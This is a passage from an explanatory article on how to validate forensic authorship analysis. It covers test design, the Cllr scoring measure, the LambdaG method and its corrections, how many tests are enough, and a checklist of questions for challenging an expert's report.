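Volunteers at a similar company could supply such texts. Barlow and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how close a match has to be. The analyst therefore has to choose, and an opposing expert can challenge that choice.

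Analysts must also choose which text to hold fixed when pairing texts, a choice they call anchoring. They can compare the complaint with emails by many people who didn't write it, which shows how often it matches an innocent person. Or they can compare A's emails with many letters that A didn't write, which shows how often A matches other people's letters. The two designs can give systematically different likelihood ratios, and researchers have not settled which is better for authorship. Fixing A's emails has a particular advantage for an accused person, because it would reveal whether A's writing style is so average that it attracts false matches.

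The people in the test must be new to the program. Otherwise, it may recognise writers from its training data, and its score will be a poor measure of how well it works on new ones. Ghatpande and colleagues divided their 2,287 Japanese bloggers into five groups, with no person in more than one. In each round, they used two groups to train the program, one to help tune the embedding systems, one to supply the pairs for converting scores into likelihood ratios, and one for the test. The groups then swapped roles. Chatbots' training data are secret, so testing a chatbot requires unpublished texts.

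Some trials should leave the real author off the list of candidates, and the analyst should count how often the method names somebody anyway. Others should include letters that a colleague has written in imitation of someone else, and letters that a chatbot has polished. Imitations need testing because a forger's mistakes can help the forgery. When Jamie Starbuck imitated his wife's emails, he used semicolons even more often than she did. A linguist might recognize this as overdone imitation, but Barlow and colleagues warn that LambdaG in its original form would add to the score each time a semicolon appeared.

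The analyst should fix the features, the threshold and the number of tests before seeing the complaint. A threshold set just above the highest score any wrong author received in a test will produce no false positives in that test, but the analyst can only find out whether it works by checking it on new texts. It also helps if the analyst doesn't know whom the company suspects, since case information can influence what analysts notice.

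Finally, the analyst should publish the code, the settings and every wrong answer, or at least give them to the accused person's expert, so that other people can find mistakes. Barlow and colleagues reran the published LambdaG analysis on ten of its original collections of texts, and their scores differed from the earlier ones by only 0.012 on average.

### A test with the wrong topics

Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, examined what happens when a test ignores a difference in topic. They used product reviews, represented by counts of 140 common words and punctuation marks. Their imaginary case compared a review of a beauty product with a review of a film or television programme. They divided the reviewers into six groups, using two for the test pairs, two as the reference population and two for calibration, and rotated the groups until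 each had been used for all three purposes.

In the first experiment, the researchers ran the whole analysis on pairs of beauty and film reviews, which matched the conditions of the case. For comparison, they repeated it under three other conditions: groceries against phones, household goods against electronics, and pairs with any combination of topics. An analyst who took a figure from one of these three would be reporting how well the method works on a different problem.

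The second experiment kept the beauty and film reviews as the test pairs but took the reference and calibration texts from the other combinations. This mistake is easier to miss because only the background data are wrong. The researchers concluded that validation must reflect the conditions of the case and use relevant data, or it could mislead a court.

The study used only reviews and varied only their topics, but the same problem could easily arise in an office. Suppose a program links 90% of pairs of texts by the same author. In a test where different people write about different things, it wrongly links 3% of pairs by different authors, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 30. When different people all write about the same manager, it wrongly links 15%, and the ratio falls to 6. With fifty equally likely authors, a match would mean a 38% chance that A is the author using the first test's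 error rate, but 11% using the second's.

Grant describes a criminal case in which the expert used a voice comparison system that had not been tested under realistic conditions. When the forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison later tested it under such conditions, it performed much worse, so the figures given to the court had overstated the evidence.

### Scoring a method with Cllr

Accuracy is a crude way to score a test because it counts a hesitant mistake and a confident mistake as equally bad. The usual measure for methods that produce likelihood ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which charges a penalty for each ratio:

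Cllr = ½ × [(1/Nₛ) × Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRₛ) + (1/N_d) × Σ log₂(1 + LR_d)]

The first sum covers the Nₛ same-author pairs, and the second covers the N_d different-author pairs. A same-author pair adds little to its sum if its ratio is high, and a different-author pair adds little if its ratio is low. Here is an invented test with four pairs.

| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | 3 | 0.42 |
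| Same author | 7 | 0.19 |
| Different authors | 1/3 | 0.42 |
| Different authors | 1/7 | 0.19 |

The average penalty is about 0.30 for each kind of pair, so Cllr is 0.30. If the program had given the last pair a ratio of 7, that pair's penalty would have been 3 and Cllr would have risen to 1.01. A ratio of 1,000 would have raised Cllr to about 2.7, although in either case the program would still have been correct on three of the four pairs.

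A program that gives every pair a likelihood ratio of 1 receives a penalty of 1 each time, so a Cllr of 1 means that the system is uninformative. A court would do better to ignore a system that scores above 1. Lower values are better, but researchers have not agreed on a threshold for a good one. The best system in the Japanese study scored 0.32 and still misjudged about 9% of pairs when the researchers balanced the two kinds of error.

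Cllr also depends heavily on the texts. With the usual calibration, LambdaG scored 0.22 on a collection of chat logs and 0.89 on academic papers. Because Cllr gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, a method can have a decent Cllr and still produce more false positives than a court or employer should accept. An expert's report should therefore state the false positive rate separately.

### LambdaG and scarce data

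A full test needs a lot of writing, because the reference population, the calibration pairs and the validation pairs should each come from different people. Ishihara and colleagues, some of whom do casework, acknowledge that even experts who have plenty of text by the defendant can struggle to collect enough by others.

The LambdaG corrections address part of this problem. LambdaG first hides the subject matter by replacing most words that carry it with their part of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then builds a statistical model of the candidate's grammar from the known writings, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it. It builds 30 more models from randomly chosen sentences by the reference population, each with as many sentences as the candidate's sample. For every word in the questioned text, it compares the candidate's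 model with the others:

λ(word) = average over the 30 models of log [P(word | candidate's grammar) / P(word | reference grammar)]

The text's score is the sum of its words' contributions. A phrase that the candidate uses often and other people seldom use raises the score, and a phrase more typical of the reference population lowers it. An analyst can therefore point to the phrases that produced the result.

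The sum looks like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio but greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 10,000 has a logarithm of 4, yet many raw LambdaG scores fall between 50 and 100, and one newspaper text scored more than 3,300. On each of the twelve collections in the original study, the raw scores had a Cllr above 1, even though they usually pointed in the right direction. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repetition is the cause. Once a writer has used "on the other hand", a second use is less surprising, but the sum counts it as new evidence.

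Both of their corrections shrink the score. One divides it by the square root of the number of words in the questioned text. The other, the Hapax Correction, multiplies it by the share of words that occur only once (hapax legomena), counted after LambdaG has hidden the subject matter. Suppose a 400-word text has a raw score of 20 and contains 40 words that occur once. The first correction gives 20/20 = 1, a likelihood ratio of 10. The Hapax Correction gives 20 × 40/400 = 2, a ratio of 100. An analyst who chose a correction after seeing both results could make the evidence ten times stronger in this example, so the plan should state which one will be used.

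In July 2026 Barlow and colleagues compared the corrections with ordinary calibration on 8,380 test problems from fifteen collections of English texts. The Hapax Correction did better in 45.4% of tests, with each collection weighted equally. When it did worse, its Cllr was within 5% of the better method's in more than half of those tests. The table shows six of the collections.

| Texts | Cllr with ordinary calibration | Cllr with the Hapax Correction |
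|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.313 |
| Enron company emails | 0.518 | 0.479 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.713 | 0.739 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.808 | 0.856 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.777 |

The Hapax Correction outperformed ordinary calibration slightly less than half the time, which is a good result for a method that needs no calibration texts. Its advantage is greatest when data are scarce. Only 40 problems were available for ordinary calibration on a second collection of company emails, and only 60 on tweets, and in some of these tests it produced a Cllr above 1. On tweets, the Hapax Correction's Cllr stayed at 0.39 or below, even with only 500 words by the candidate. An analyst with suitable writing from sixty people could use all sixty to build the reference models and check the method, without setting aside a third group for calibration.

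On text messages of 100 to 500 words, ordinary calibration outperformed the Hapax Correction in 80% of the conditions. With about 100 words of known writing, the correction gave misleading results because nearly every word in such a short text is new. The researchers tested it only in English and can't yet explain mathematically why it works. The correction reduces the amount of data an analyst needs, but they say a linguist must still validate it for each case.

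### How many tests are enough?

A method that makes no mistakes in a test may still make mistakes later. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the results leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a method produces no false positives in 300 tests, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no false positives. One false positive in 300 tests puts the limit at about 1.6%.

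*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) describes a decision-maker, Alice, weighing the opinion of an examiner, Bert, that two items share a source. She doesn't have to accept a likelihood ratio from Bert, because she can ask how often he reached the same conclusion in tests with known answers. The more tests there are, the stronger his opinion can be as evidence for her.

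In a simple version of Alice's reasoning, she considers every error rate equally likely before seeing any results. If Bert then judges n same-author pairs and n different-author pairs without error, her likelihood ratio for his next match is n + 1.

| Tests of each kind, all correct | Highest plausible false positive rate | Alice's likelihood ratio for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 11 |
| 300 | 1% | 301 |
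| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,001 |

Her ratio is higher than the pessimistic rate in the middle column would suggest, because she averages over all the rates she still considers possible. Even so, it is only 11 after ten perfect tests. If an expert reports a ratio of a million after a few hundred tests, most of that figure comes from assuming that the method's formula holds far beyond what the tests could check.

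The arithmetic also requires independent tests, and tests that reuse the same people are not independent. For example, 25 authors can form 300 different-author pairs, but each author appears in 24 of them. One author with a very ordinary style could therefore produce many false matches, while a sample without such an author would provide little information about how the method performs on people like that.

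Suppose a company runs 300 tests on ten texts by each of thirty people, and a false match on one of a person's texts makes false matches on the others more likely. The equivalent number of independent tests is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of tests, m is the number of texts per person, and ρ measures how strongly one person's results are correlated. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the limit on the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only thirty, and the limit is nearly 10%. Testing more people is therefore more useful than collecting more texts from the same ones.

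Universities can run a large test more easily than most employers. Many have thousands of essays that students submitted before ChatGPT appeared, which were almost certainly written by people. If a detector flagged none of 3,000 such essays by 3,000 students, its false positive rate on that kind of work would probably be below 0.1%. This evidence would be weaker if the detector's training data included those essays, and it wouldn't cover students who use permitted grammar tools that rewrite sentences.

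### Can one test cover many cases?

Testing everything from scratch for each case would be slow and expensive, so some researchers have proposed standard procedures. But they disagree about how far testing a procedure can replace testing for the individual case.

Juola based his proposal on the Rowling analysis, which kept only authors who ranked in the top two on every test. The general version uses three to five comparison authors and lets the analyst choose beforehand how many tests to run.

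With four candidates, each extra test a suspect must pass halves the risk of accepting an innocent one but gives the real author another chance to fail. On the assumptions Juola used for Rowling, going from four tests to ten would cut false acceptances from 6% to 0.1% but raise false rejections from 15% to 34%.

These calculated rates assume not only that the tests are independent, but also that an innocent suspect's writing resembles the questioned text no more than the comparison authors' writing does. Someone with an average style, or the same background as the real author, might finish in the top two 70% of the time in each test. The chance of passing all four would then be 24%, about four times as high. Juola (2019), in *The Rowling Protocol, Steven Bannon, and Rogue POTUS Staff*, later analysed the protocol's accuracy in theory and in practice, and concluded that it was accurate and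 easy to understand. That is stronger support than the original calculation, though a trial on one kind of text can't show how the protocol performs on another.

Grant argues that researchers should validate a complete procedure for answering a particular kind of case question, not a feature, a program or an individual expert. One procedure might cover emails of 50 to 250 words with only a few possible authors, and another might cover a single suspect when the list of other possible authors is open. Each procedure would specify every decision, from selecting the features to wording the conclusion, and several analysts would test it on texts of known authorship to measure its errors.

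Before choosing a procedure, a case manager would ask whether the list of candidates is closed and who has the evidence for that. The manager would also ask whether one person wrote the questioned text, whether it is long enough, and whether the known writings differ from it in genre or audience. Some answers should lead the manager to turn the case down. Grant worked on the case of the terrorism suspect Dhiren Barot and worries that today he might refuse such a case as impossible, although he still thinks his conclusion was right.

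Grant doesn't accept the PAN competitions as validation for casework. Ainsworth and Juola praised them as a model for other forensic sciences because researchers test their methods on shared texts and publish the results. Grant agrees that this has improved the methods. But the competitions did not use forensic texts or measure how strongly the evidence supported one explanation over another, and they ignored contextual bias. He thinks the organisers could fix these problems.

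Casework also pushes analysts to change their methods, as Clarke and Grant found in a terrorism case. In February 2018 an eco-extremist blog claimed responsibility for a bomb found in an Edinburgh park the month before. Police later arrested Nikolaos Karvounakis, whose computers contained writings under the pen name Archegonos. Grant had worked with the police for more than three years by then and no longer felt independent, so he brought in Isobelle Clarke. Following his own procedure, he withheld the 1,864-word claim until she had picked out phrases that Archegonos repeated and the other writers didn't use.

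The comparison authors were the other contributors to two magazines that Archegonos had compiled, so they shared his politics and often his subjects. Clarke ranked 465 pairs of texts by their shared phrases. The claim's closest matches were two texts by Archegonos, in 16th and 30th place, and the closest text by any other named author came 45th. She also searched English essays by Greek learners for the distinctive phrases and found none, so the phrases were unlikely to be simply typical of Greek speakers. Karvounakis pleaded guilty to a terrorism offence and received a prison sentence of eight years and four months.

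The analysis was careful, and its closely matched comparison authors made it a harder test than random bloggers would have. But Clarke and Grant adapted the impostors method for this case, so no earlier test had measured their version's error rate. Archegonos's known writings totalled 25,173 words, while most of the other authors had contributed a single text of at most 6,353 words. An author with far more text tends to share more phrases with any document. The ranking allowed for length, but the separate count of phrases found only in the claim and Archegonos's writings did not. The experts told the court that the shared features were probable if Karvounakis wrote the claim and improbable if somebody else did, but they gave no figures. The guilty plea supports their conclusion but does not establish an error rate for the method.

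Clarke and Grant argue that analysts need freedom to adapt a method to its context, and that the push for validation has to allow for this. That is reasonable, but adapting a method creates a new one, whose error rate is unknown until somebody tests it. Analysts should therefore test the adapted version on other people's texts before applying it to the suspect's.

One large test can cover many cases if they share the conditions that affect accuracy. A trial on formal letters and emails from several hundred office workers would be useful to many employers but a poor guide to text messages or letters in German. Grant would add a local check, in which the analyst tries the method on texts that the candidates in the case are known to have written. Such a check can expose a serious failure but can't establish a low error rate. If the method gets five out of five right, its true error rate could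 still be as high as 45%. If the real author may not be among the candidates, the analyst can't run a local check on that person's writing.

*The Influence of Validation Data* points out that it remains a matter of personal judgement whether a test resembles a case closely enough. A report should therefore describe the test in enough detail for readers to make that judgement themselves and, if they see reason to, disagree with the expert.

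### Questions to put to a report

Juola's *Standards, the Standards-Making Process, and their Relevance to Stylometry* calls for a list of "guard rails and red lines" that would show when an analysis is untrustworthy. An investigator or an accused person can start with the following questions. A result that gets a bad answer to any question in the first list should not be treated as proof, though it might still be worth following up as a lead.

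- How do we know who wrote the known writings? If a secretary or a ghostwriter produced them, the analysis has compared the wrong person.
- Has anyone tested this method on texts of known authorship in similar conditions? If not, it has no known error rate for the case.
- Had the program already seen the people in the test? If so, the score may measure memory.
- Could the method answer "none of these", and how often did it do so when the real author was missing? A method that always names someone is useful only if other evidence shows that the author is on the list.
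- Did the analyst choose the features or threshold after seeing the questioned text? If so, the reported error rate doesn't apply until the analyst repeats the test on new texts.
- How many methods did the analyst try, and what did each of them show? An analyst who won't answer may have reported only the one that pointed to the suspect.
- Can another expert obtain the same texts and settings and repeat the analysis? If not, the accused person has no way to find a mistake.

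Bad answers to the questions below weaken the evidence without necessarily destroying it, but several together may leave little of value.

- How many different people were in the test? Thirty people who each supplied ten texts are much closer to thirty tests than to three hundred.
- How do the test texts differ from those in the case? A gap of one year where the case has a gap of two matters less than a change from emails to formal letters.
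- Is the likelihood ratio larger than the tests can support? A reader can replace it with the more modest figure that the error rates allow.
- Did the analyst know whom the client suspected? This matters less if the analyst had fixed every decision in advance.
- Could an editor, a chatbot or an imitator have changed the questioned text? The answer depends on who had access to it and to the suspect's writing.
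- Has the program changed since the test? A new version may be better, but the old error rate belongs to the old one.
- Can the expert say what the suspect does in writing that other possible authors don't? If not, the accused person can challenge the program's record but not its reasons for naming them.
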